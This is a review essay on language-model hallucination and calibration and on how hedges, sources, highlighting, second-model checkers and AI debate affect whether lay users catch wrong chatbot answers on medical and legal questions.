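Models tend to make more mistakes about facts that appear rarely in their training text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear often. The danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin must appear in many texts too, but a city's deadline for returning a tenant's deposit might appear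 in only one or two. A lay user's legal question may therefore depend on a fact that the model is likely to get wrong.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that developers do little to encourage that answer.

### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on standard tests, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On these tests, a model with 60% confidence in an answer scores an average of 0.6 points by giving it and none by declining, so always guessing gives the best expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

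Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtracts t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer held with 60% confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to decline. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and the model should answer.

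In the *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 obscure factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores.

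| | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones without the check, but only one wrong answer for every three right ones with it. Yet on a test that counts only right answers, the check lowers all four models' scores, so a developer competing for the top score would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty.

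Stating the rule did not by itself make the models careful enough. They declined more often as the penalty rose, but without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers they gave were right, although the instructions told them to answer only when they were more than three-quarters sure.

Users rarely say how confident a chatbot should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so the chatbot has to infer this threshold. The right threshold depends partly on how often the user catches errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but no harm if the user catches it. For a user who catches 80% of errors, a wrong answer does on average 1.8 times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the chatbot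 should answer when it is at least 64% confident. For a user who catches 10%, the ratio is 8.1 and the threshold is 89%. A tentative answer could therefore be useful to a pharmacist but worse than no answer for the electrician.

This reasoning assumes that she will turn to a better source after reading "I don't know." If she has nobody else to ask and would otherwise act on a guess that is right half the time, an answer that is right 60% of the time still helps her.

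### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can give an answer with a probability that it is right, instead of choosing between answering and declining. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this. It earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the square of the difference between that score and its stated confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence therefore earns 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.9² = 0.81 at 90% confidence, but only 0.5² = 0.25 at 50%.

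If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so the model scores highest by stating its confidence accurately. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right. Not every penalty has both properties. Under a common alternative, the logarithmic score, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, scores higher than an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence.

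Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from some questions, so the model lacked information it needed to answer them. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| | Rewarded only for right answers | Rewarded for right answers and calibration |
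|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on questions like those in training | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on those questions | 37 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy on six other sets of questions | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on those sets | 46 points | 21 points |

The new reward nearly eliminated overconfidence on familiar questions while barely reducing accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The original model had been off by 40 points, and ordinary training had made it worse. Even so, an error of 21 points would be too large for a question about a drug interaction. None of the six other question sets consisted of requests for advice, and the method needs questions with known answers, which are scarce for leases and symptoms.

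Good calibration is also not enough to make a warning useful. A model that is right 62% of the time and labels every answer "62% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from the label which answers to check. Given a right answer and a wrong one, the trained model expressed more confidence in the right one about 69% of the time, much better than the 50% for the model rewarded only for right answers. However, it still expressed more confidence in many wrong answers than in right ones.

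### What readers take from the wording

Much of the information in a model's internal confidence never reaches the reader. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 301 American adults read models' answers and judged how likely each was to be right. When the models explained their answers in their usual way, people rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, while the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer at least 75% of the time.

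People also overestimated how accurate the multiple-choice answers were, partly because of how the questions were chosen. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, and only about half of the multiple-choice answers were right. Someone used to better answers could reasonably have expected more. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

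The researchers then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely. They were also more confident in answers with long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, than in those with short ones, and least confident in a bare statement of about nine words. Yet people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the electrician's case, the paragraph of reasons about ibuprofen probably made the answer more convincing but no easier to judge.

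Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit of honest wording by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these ratings, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation from existing ratings, so it does not show how people would respond to a chatbot that always worded its answers this way.

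Better judgments of the model did not lead to better answers. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants could choose their own answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The model was right about half the time overall, so participants had evidently noticed some of its weaker answers, but they did not have better ones. A lay user who learns that an answer is doubtful therefore needs another source to consult.

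The exact phrase matters a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began.

| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so part of the gap between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could be chance. The gap between 4% and 52% is far too large to be chance. "I'm not sure" was the most common expression of doubt that the study collected from chat models. If a model uses it for answers that are right half the time, and users respond as people did in the study, they will disregard nearly all of the right ones.

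Another early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), used medical questions. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, putting such words before an answer affected both reliance and trust, but the results depended heavily on the phrasing. These effects may be weaker in ordinary use. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, an answer's wording hardly predicted whether the user would question it.

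### Conflicting readings of "85% confident"

A percentage is less vague than "pretty sure", and most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But the participants disagreed about what the number measured. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

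The eight interviewees, aged 16 to 29, are too few to show how common each reading is. The difference still matters, because someone who thinks "85% confident" means "checked" has less reason to phone a pharmacist than someone who thinks it means a 15% chance of error.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half the answers were wrong, and the wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others showed source icons, a label of high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that suggested agreement or doubt among sources.

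The indicators had small effects. On a five-point accuracy scale, people gave an average of 3.77 to answers marked as high-confidence and 3.62 to those marked as low-confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The marking changed ratings about as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right. The study therefore shows whether people respond to indicators, but not whether accurate indicators would help them. Participants also rated a screenshot rather than deciding whether to take a drug.

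Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. This matters less for lay users, who often never learn whether an answer was right. The electrician would be deciding what to do before finding out, when the indicators still had some effect.

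People who had seen a high-confidence indicator later lost more trust than people who had seen a low one. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable. This loss of trust gives developers a commercial reason to be cautious, but the reason is much weaker when users can't discover errors.

Participants were more sceptical of medical answers than of the others regardless of the indicator, rating their accuracy 3.60 on average, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics. This counts against the idea that people believe chatbots most readily in unfamiliar subjects. But each topic had only one question, and the medical answer ended by telling people to consult a healthcare professional, which may have lowered its ratings. Participants also showed no sign of telling right answers from wrong ones better in medicine than in the other topics, so their wariness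 would have led them to doubt good advice as well as bad.

### When warnings stop working

A chatbot that hedges every answer doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 50 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, acting on a wrong one costs $500, and a $10 call to a pharmacist exposes 90% of errors. Suppose also that a more selective chatbot hedges only 100 answers, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones.

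| | Answers | Wrong | Average loss avoided per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot hedges everything | 1,000 | 50 | $22.50 |
| Selective chatbot, hedged answers | 100 | 40 | $180 |
| Selective chatbot, other answers | 900 | 10 | $5 |

With the first chatbot, each call is worth making on average, but the user would have to make 1,000 of them. Few people would do that. Most would probably learn that ignoring the hedge usually does no harm, and then ignore it when it matters. With the second chatbot, the user makes 100 calls, finds 36 of the 50 errors and has no reason to call about the other answers.

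Selective hedging also has a drawback, because an answer without a warning may seem safer than it is. In the example, ten errors have no warning, and users will accept all ten if they take a missing warning as proof that someone has checked.

Users can also take a warning too seriously. Of the selective chatbot's 100 hedged answers, 60 are right. A user who rejects them, as people did with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", avoids 40 errors but loses 60 good answers. This may be worthwhile for a question about a drug, where one error can do great harm, but not for a recipe. Warren and colleagues describe a study in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject right answers. For someone who can reach a pharmacist, calling is better than accepting or rejecting the answer unchecked, because the pharmacist can catch most of the errors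 and confirm most of the good advice.

### What to tell someone who cannot check

A useful warning would give the electrician something she can do without knowing pharmacology. It could name the doubtful part of the answer, the missing fact that would change it, and the person who could settle the question. For example, a chatbot could tell her that ibuprofen often eases knee pain, but that the chatbot doesn't know what other medicines her father takes. It could add that she should not give him ibuprofen if he takes a blood thinner such as warfarin, and that a pharmacist can check his medicines over the phone.

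When a model says which part of its answer it is unsure of, the user has less to check. A tenant who reads that her whole letter "may contain errors" has to check everything or nothing, but if the warning is about the 21-day deadline, she can look up that one number. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted the parts that people should fact-check to be in bold. Researchers have tested this kind of warning by highlighting text. Besides the study in which people rejected more right answers, Warren and colleagues cite work by Do and colleagues, in which highlighting passages according to how factual they were made answers easier to validate and increased people's trust, though more trust is a benefit only if the highlights are in the right places.

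A model needs a different kind of estimate when the user may have left out an important fact. If someone asks "Can my father take ibuprofen for his knee?" without mentioning that he takes warfarin, the model can be certain about the pharmacology and still give dangerous advice. Kalai and colleagues leave such cases out of their analysis because the error can't be detected from the question and answer alone. Damani's training came closer by removing paragraphs the model needed, but each of those questions made clear which facts an answer required, while the ibuprofen question gives no sign that anything is missing.

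*Towards Better Health Conversations* found that people like a chatbot that asks for missing facts, but no study described here shows that they then make safer decisions. A chatbot can also state what its answer depends on without asking, as in "not if he takes a blood thinner". This requires no extra turn and still works if the user leaves after reading the answer. None of the experiments described here compared the two approaches.

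Advice about whom to ask is common but rarely tested on its own. Warren's medical answers all told people to consult a healthcare professional, so there was no comparison group without that advice. A specific referral seems likely to work better than a general one. A pharmacist can answer the warfarin question for free in a few minutes, while "a healthcare professional" may suggest an appointment that the electrician can't afford. A question about a lease might go to a tenants' advice line, and one about a debt to a non-profit counsellor.

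These ideas would be fairly simple to test. Researchers could give people right and wrong answers to medical and legal questions, each with a general disclaimer, a percentage, or a warning that names the doubtful part, the missing fact or the person to ask. Participants could search or make a call, and the researchers would count the wrong answers participants acted on and the right ones they rejected. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share of people who act on a wrong answer would require about 360 people for each kind of warning.

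### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Under its value of honesty and transparency, models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A vague disclaimer could satisfy a narrow reading of the honesty rule but would do little to help the electrician choose.

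OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025 ranked a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it does not state how much worse a wrong answer is, and how confident a model should be before answering depends on that. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice.

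Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists calibration as a property of honesty, as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. One reason it gives is that as AI grows more influential, people need to be able to trust what systems like Claude tell them. Calibration demands more than admitting uncertainty, since a model can fail at it by hedging too much as well as too little.

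Measurements of how models behave are less reassuring, though most of them predate these documents. According to OpenAI's system cards (the reports developers publish with new models), its o4-mini answered nearly every question on the obscure-facts test and got more than three-quarters wrong. Kalai and colleagues compare it with GPT-5-mini, which declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but scored slightly lower on accuracy. In their own test, GPT-5 declined only about 7% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 about 33%. When the instructions set a 75% threshold, both still gave too many wrong answers to meet it.

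These results can't show whether current models follow the current rules. The Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) says OpenAI acknowledges that its present models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and is exploring new training methods. The finding that Claude acknowledged its limits in 72% of very high-stakes guidance conversations dates from after the constitution appeared, but it does not show whether Claude did so when its answers were most likely to be wrong.

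Some developers have begun to count wrong answers against a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score", the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones. This score rewards guessing only when a model is more than 50% confident. That is better than always rewarding it, but the threshold is far too low for a question about warfarin. A system card would be more useful to lay users if it reported the error rates of a model's hedged and unhedged answers, separately for medical and legal questions. If the two rates were close, people would have little reason to pay attention to the hedges.

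## Tools that help non-experts check an answer

After a warning, the electrician knows that an answer may be wrong, but she still has to find out whether it is. Links to sources, a web search, highlighted passages, a second chatbot or a debate between two chatbots might help her. A good tool helps people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. A tool that only makes people more suspicious leads them to reject more of both, which can easily do more harm than good if the chatbot is right 95% of the time. A tool that works only for people who already understand drug interactions is also no use to the electrician.

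### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful comparison of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults eight two-choice questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, along with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

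| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

With no help, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people less curious. When Theta's answer was right, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if it came without an explanation, compared with 28% if it came with one.

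Sources helped more. Adding them to an answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. The 6-point rise could be due to chance, but sources clearly affected acceptance of right and wrong answers differently.

Chatbots nearly always give explanations with their answers, but a developer could choose to show only the sources. In this experiment, removing the explanation would have prevented about 9 more acceptances per 100 wrong answers, but lost about 6 or 7 acceptances per 100 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as rejecting a right one, removing the explanation is worthwhile only when the chatbot is wrong more than about 43% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one for the removal to be worthwhile. That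 is plausible for questions about warfarin, but not for most questions people ask.

Kim and colleagues found that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain all of that difference. Even 37% is a poor result, given that the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

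Some participants said they had rejected answers for having no links. This is a bad rule for non-experts, since a chatbot can attach links to a wrong answer too.

### Whether the source supports the claim

One way to get people to read the evidence is to make it easy to open. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 non-experts to evaluate an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could click to open two documents the system had used, in the same window. They overwhelmingly called these documents the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when the AI also gave an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak.

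The researchers had removed the names of the sources, so nobody could approve an answer just because it cited CNN, but participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. These results are encouraging, but the information people find useful doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. Participants also chose between using the AI's verdict and saying that more research was needed, and the electrician would still have to do that research.

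Reading a cited source helps only if the source supports the claim. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and unsupported statements. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work, and even these trained readers had trouble. One received invented references in a convincing academic format. Others followed links to missing or outdated pages. Several found papers whose titles fitted the question but whose contents did not support what the chatbot had implied.

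A person can discover that last kind of error only by reading the paper. Finding the right passage also took work because the chatbots often reworded what they cited. One researcher searched a paper for a three-word phrase from the chatbot's answer and found the passage only after dropping a word. People also tended to accept a summary without checking it unless they already knew the paper. Checking a citation can therefore require some of the knowledge the user lacks.

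The study was small and most participants used GPT-4o, so it can't show how often citations fail today. It does show how a check can fail even when someone is willing to make it. Two of the 16 participants used Google's Gemini, which has a button for double-checking its answers, but neither tried it.

A chatbot could make checking much easier by quoting the relevant sentence beside the claim and linking to its exact place in the source. If it quotes a medicine leaflet's warning not to combine ibuprofen with blood thinners, the electrician can see that the warning contradicts the answer, as long as she knows that warfarin is a blood thinner. A quoted statute helps a tenant less, because another section may contain an exception, or a court may have interpreted the words in a way she wouldn't expect.

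### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting could direct people to the few sentences that most need checking, but in the study that Warren and colleagues describe, people also rejected more correct answers. That is a natural response when someone sees that a passage is doubtful but has no way to check it.

Even a small increase in wrongly rejected answers can outweigh the benefit of highlights, because most answers are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. Without highlights, people accept 80% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones. With highlights, they accept 60% and 90%. People then accept 10 fewer wrong answers but also about 48 fewer right ones, even though the acceptance rate fell by 20 percentage points for wrong answers and only 5 for right ones. The highlights are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does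 nearly five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

A developer could instead remove the statements a system classifies as false. Warren and colleagues cite research in which this increased people's trust. But if the system is wrong, the user loses a correct statement and never learns it was there.

It may be better to highlight contradictions, because people can often recognise them without knowing the subject. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

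Most people still accepted the contradictory answers, and software that pointed out the contradictions might have helped them. Kim and colleagues suggest building such software but did not test it. It would not catch a wrong answer that is consistent with itself.

### Free access to search and other chatbots

Many experiments prevent participants from consulting other sources, which people at home can do whenever they like. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. They could also search the web, ask the chatbot more questions or consult a different one, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

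Participants still relied too much on the chatbot, and they were no more likely to look elsewhere when it was wrong than when it was right. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two participants opened ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Those who trusted chatbots more tended to ask the same chatbot more questions and were less likely to consult anything else.

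Asking the same chatbot a follow-up question is a weak check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, participants could also use a search engine. Those who relied most heavily on planted misinformation sometimes hesitated and asked the chatbot about it, then accepted it anyway.

The chatbot's tone also mattered. *The Decision to Verify* randomly assigned some people to a warm version, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their estimated odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice those of people given the neutral version. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable in general. The warm tone did not measurably reduce how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options,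 so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

People who consulted other AI tools more often got more questions right overall, while people who opened more ordinary web pages did not. But participants chose whether to use another AI, and those who did may have been more careful or better at asking questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that a second chatbot is a better check than a search engine.

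The data give some reason to suspect this. If opening AI pages made people more accurate, each person should have done better on the questions for which they opened more of them than usual, but they did not. This comparison isn't decisive either, because people may consult more sources on the questions they find hardest, which would hide a real benefit. The link between opening AI pages and accuracy was clear only when the original chatbot was right, so other AI tools may have reassured people about good answers without helping them catch bad ones.

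Web search may still be useful despite its poor results here. Most of the questions concerned facts on which sources conflict, and the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so anyone who searched was likely to find the same mistake. For example, one question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and the answer depends on whether an Estonian law of 2000 counts. Search should work better for a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, because reputable medical pages agree about the danger.

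Searching online can make people too confident in a chatbot's answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people research GPT-4's answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 and some without. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

### A second model as checker

A user could ask a second model to flag mistakes in a chatbot's answer. Suppose the chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of the 950 right ones, or about 48. The table compares a checker that catches 35 of the 50 errors with one that catches only 15 because it makes many of the same mistakes as the first model. The last two rows use the earlier assumptions that acting on a wrong answer costs $500 and that a $10 call to a pharmacist exposes 90% of errors.

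| | Few shared mistakes | Many shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Flags that are real | 42% | 24% |
| Unflagged answers that are wrong | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| Average loss avoided by calling about a flagged answer | $191 | $108 |
| Average loss avoided by calling about an unflagged answer | $7 | $17 |

Most flags are false alarms in both cases, so a user who rejects every flagged answer loses more good advice than bad. A flag is still a very good reason to call a pharmacist.

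The larger difference is in the answers the checker does not flag. With few shared mistakes, calling about them isn't worth $10 each, so the electrician can make about 83 calls instead of 1,000 and still find 31 or 32 of the 50 errors. With many shared mistakes, calling about an unflagged answer is worth more than it costs, so she can no longer use the checker to decide when to stop, although it may well make her feel that she can stop.

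Models are likely to share some mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. In the film experiments, for example, all three leading models failed the question about the least familiar film. None of the studies described here measured how often two chatbots give the same wrong medical or legal advice, so we can't tell which column of the table is closer to the truth.

Two models will also miss the same fact if the user leaves it out of both questions. If the electrician doesn't mention warfarin to either chatbot, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

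Asking the same model again in a new conversation takes less effort, and it catches answers that were little more than guesses. In Kalai and colleagues' tests of obscure facts, declining to answer whenever two answers disagreed removed more wrong answers than right ones. Users can see that two dates differ without knowing the subject. But a model that has learned a false claim may repeat it every time, and everyday questions are usually less obscure than the ones tested.

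When a checker objects, someone has to decide whether the objection is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied this with AI judges on code and logic problems. A critic improved the judges' decisions only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a longer debate.

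If the judge were an electrician with a question about medicines, a chatbot would easily meet the condition about ability, but she would find it harder to meet the condition about testing its claims. In two of the five pairs of models, the judges tested much less once a critic had joined in, and debate did not help them. People may also test less and treat the critic's opinion as final.

### Two models arguing opposite sides

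Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two models defend different answers, and a person decides between them. A critic may not point out an error, but a debater has to look for errors because it is instructed to argue against the other answer. The hope is that lies will be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

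Khan and colleagues (2024) provided important early evidence for debate, in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write that these debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that judges did better when the debaters were made more persuasive. Recchia and colleagues note that judges with a single adviser became less accurate when the adviser was stronger, because they were more likely to agree with it even though it argued for the wrong answer as often as the right one. Later experiments without a hidden text did not consistently find that debate helped.

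Two recent trials with lay judges had positive results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptics. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, the share of correct judgments rose from 63% to 70%. After a conversation with one copy, which argued for a randomly chosen side, it fell from 61% to 60%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was large among people with mainstream views, but among sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

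Debate was especially helpful to people who began with a right answer but had little confidence in it. They abandoned that answer 41% of the time after hearing from a single adviser and 12% of the time after a debate. This is encouraging for lay users, who will often be unsure of a correct hunch.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people on 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while a single adviser made no significant difference. When people answered a related question instead of the one debated, 58% were right, which was too close to the 50% expected from guessing to show that they had learned something they could use elsewhere.

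The comparison with a single adviser makes debate look better than it should, because the adviser in both trials was wrong half the time and a real chatbot is usually right. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, a user who believes everything it says will be too. Lay judges who saw a debate were right 58% or 70% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable because the questions differed, but a debate could easily persuade people to abandon good advice.

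Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of the four questions each person saw. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a chatbot, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. Following the model's own answers would have given 75%. The arguments helped people when the model was wrong, but also made them less willing to move towards its answer in general. This reluctance is useful if the model is often wrong but harmful if it is nearly always right. People questioned GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, and saw a single pair of arguments, not a full debate.

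Debate also takes time, about 11 minutes per claim in the trial by Rahman and colleagues. The electrician could call a pharmacist in that time. If she can't, she could at least learn from a debate what to look up. If a model has to argue against giving her father ibuprofen, its argument will probably cover blood thinners, even if she has not mentioned them.

Pooling several people's judgments may help more than a longer discussion. When Carro and colleagues combined judgments in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Having people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Someone asking a chatbot about a lease alone has no other judgments to pool. Her own confidence would be only a rough guide, since people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were still wrong a quarter of the time.

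### Whether help makes people worse at checking alone

A tool can improve users' judgments while they are using it but weaken their ability to judge without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab, followed 67 people over four weeks as they judged whether news headlines paired with images were real or fake. In each of three sessions, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items without it.

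The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. The researchers had already removed the items it got wrong, so its advice was unusually good and participants had little reason to reject it. The gain therefore can't show whether they would have caught the chatbot's mistakes.

When participants judged new items without the chatbot at the end of each session, their accuracy was 15 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items that they took for real. Conner-Simons reports in MIT's own account, *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, that roughly a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes.

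This is concerning, but it is weak evidence of a lasting loss of skill. The researchers recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks. All 67 who remained used the chatbot, so the study had no comparison group of people who judged news items for four weeks without it. Boredom, tiredness or harder items could explain part of the decline.

The judgments people made at the start of each session are a better test of lasting skill, because they came two weeks after the last use of the chatbot. Accuracy on these fell by about 7 points, but the margin of error ranged from a 15-point fall to a rise of nearly 2 points. Some of the larger decline at the end of sessions may therefore have been temporary, and Rani and colleagues suggest short-term dependence or fatigue as possible causes. A new experiment should randomly assign some people to work without the chatbot throughout.

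Such a loss would matter less for some users. The electrician, for example, can't judge drug interactions, so she has no such skill to lose. But she could lose the habit of looking things up, which the study did not measure, or get worse at noticing when an answer sounds odd.

Danry told Conner-Simons that an AI which asks questions is more likely to teach people to judge for themselves than one which gives direct answers. In the study, people whose chatbot more often asked guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before each session's help began. But the researchers did not assign people to different chatbot styles, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Questions also slow people down, which may suit someone learning to recognise fake photographs but not someone who needs a quick answer about taking ibuprofen.

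### Getting the question to a human expert

A chatbot that tells the electrician to ask a pharmacist could also write a short message listing her father's medicines, the proposed dose and the point in doubt. It could then offer to send the message or make the call.

None of the trials described here tested such a tool. KFF's polling shows that many people follow up with a doctor after using AI, but not how often the doctor corrects the chatbot's answer. Visani Scozzi and colleagues describe a doctoral student in finance who was confused by a wordy answer and said they would need to ask their professor about it, but then turned to Google. Even people who know an expert may choose whatever is quickest, so the route to the expert has to be very easy to use.

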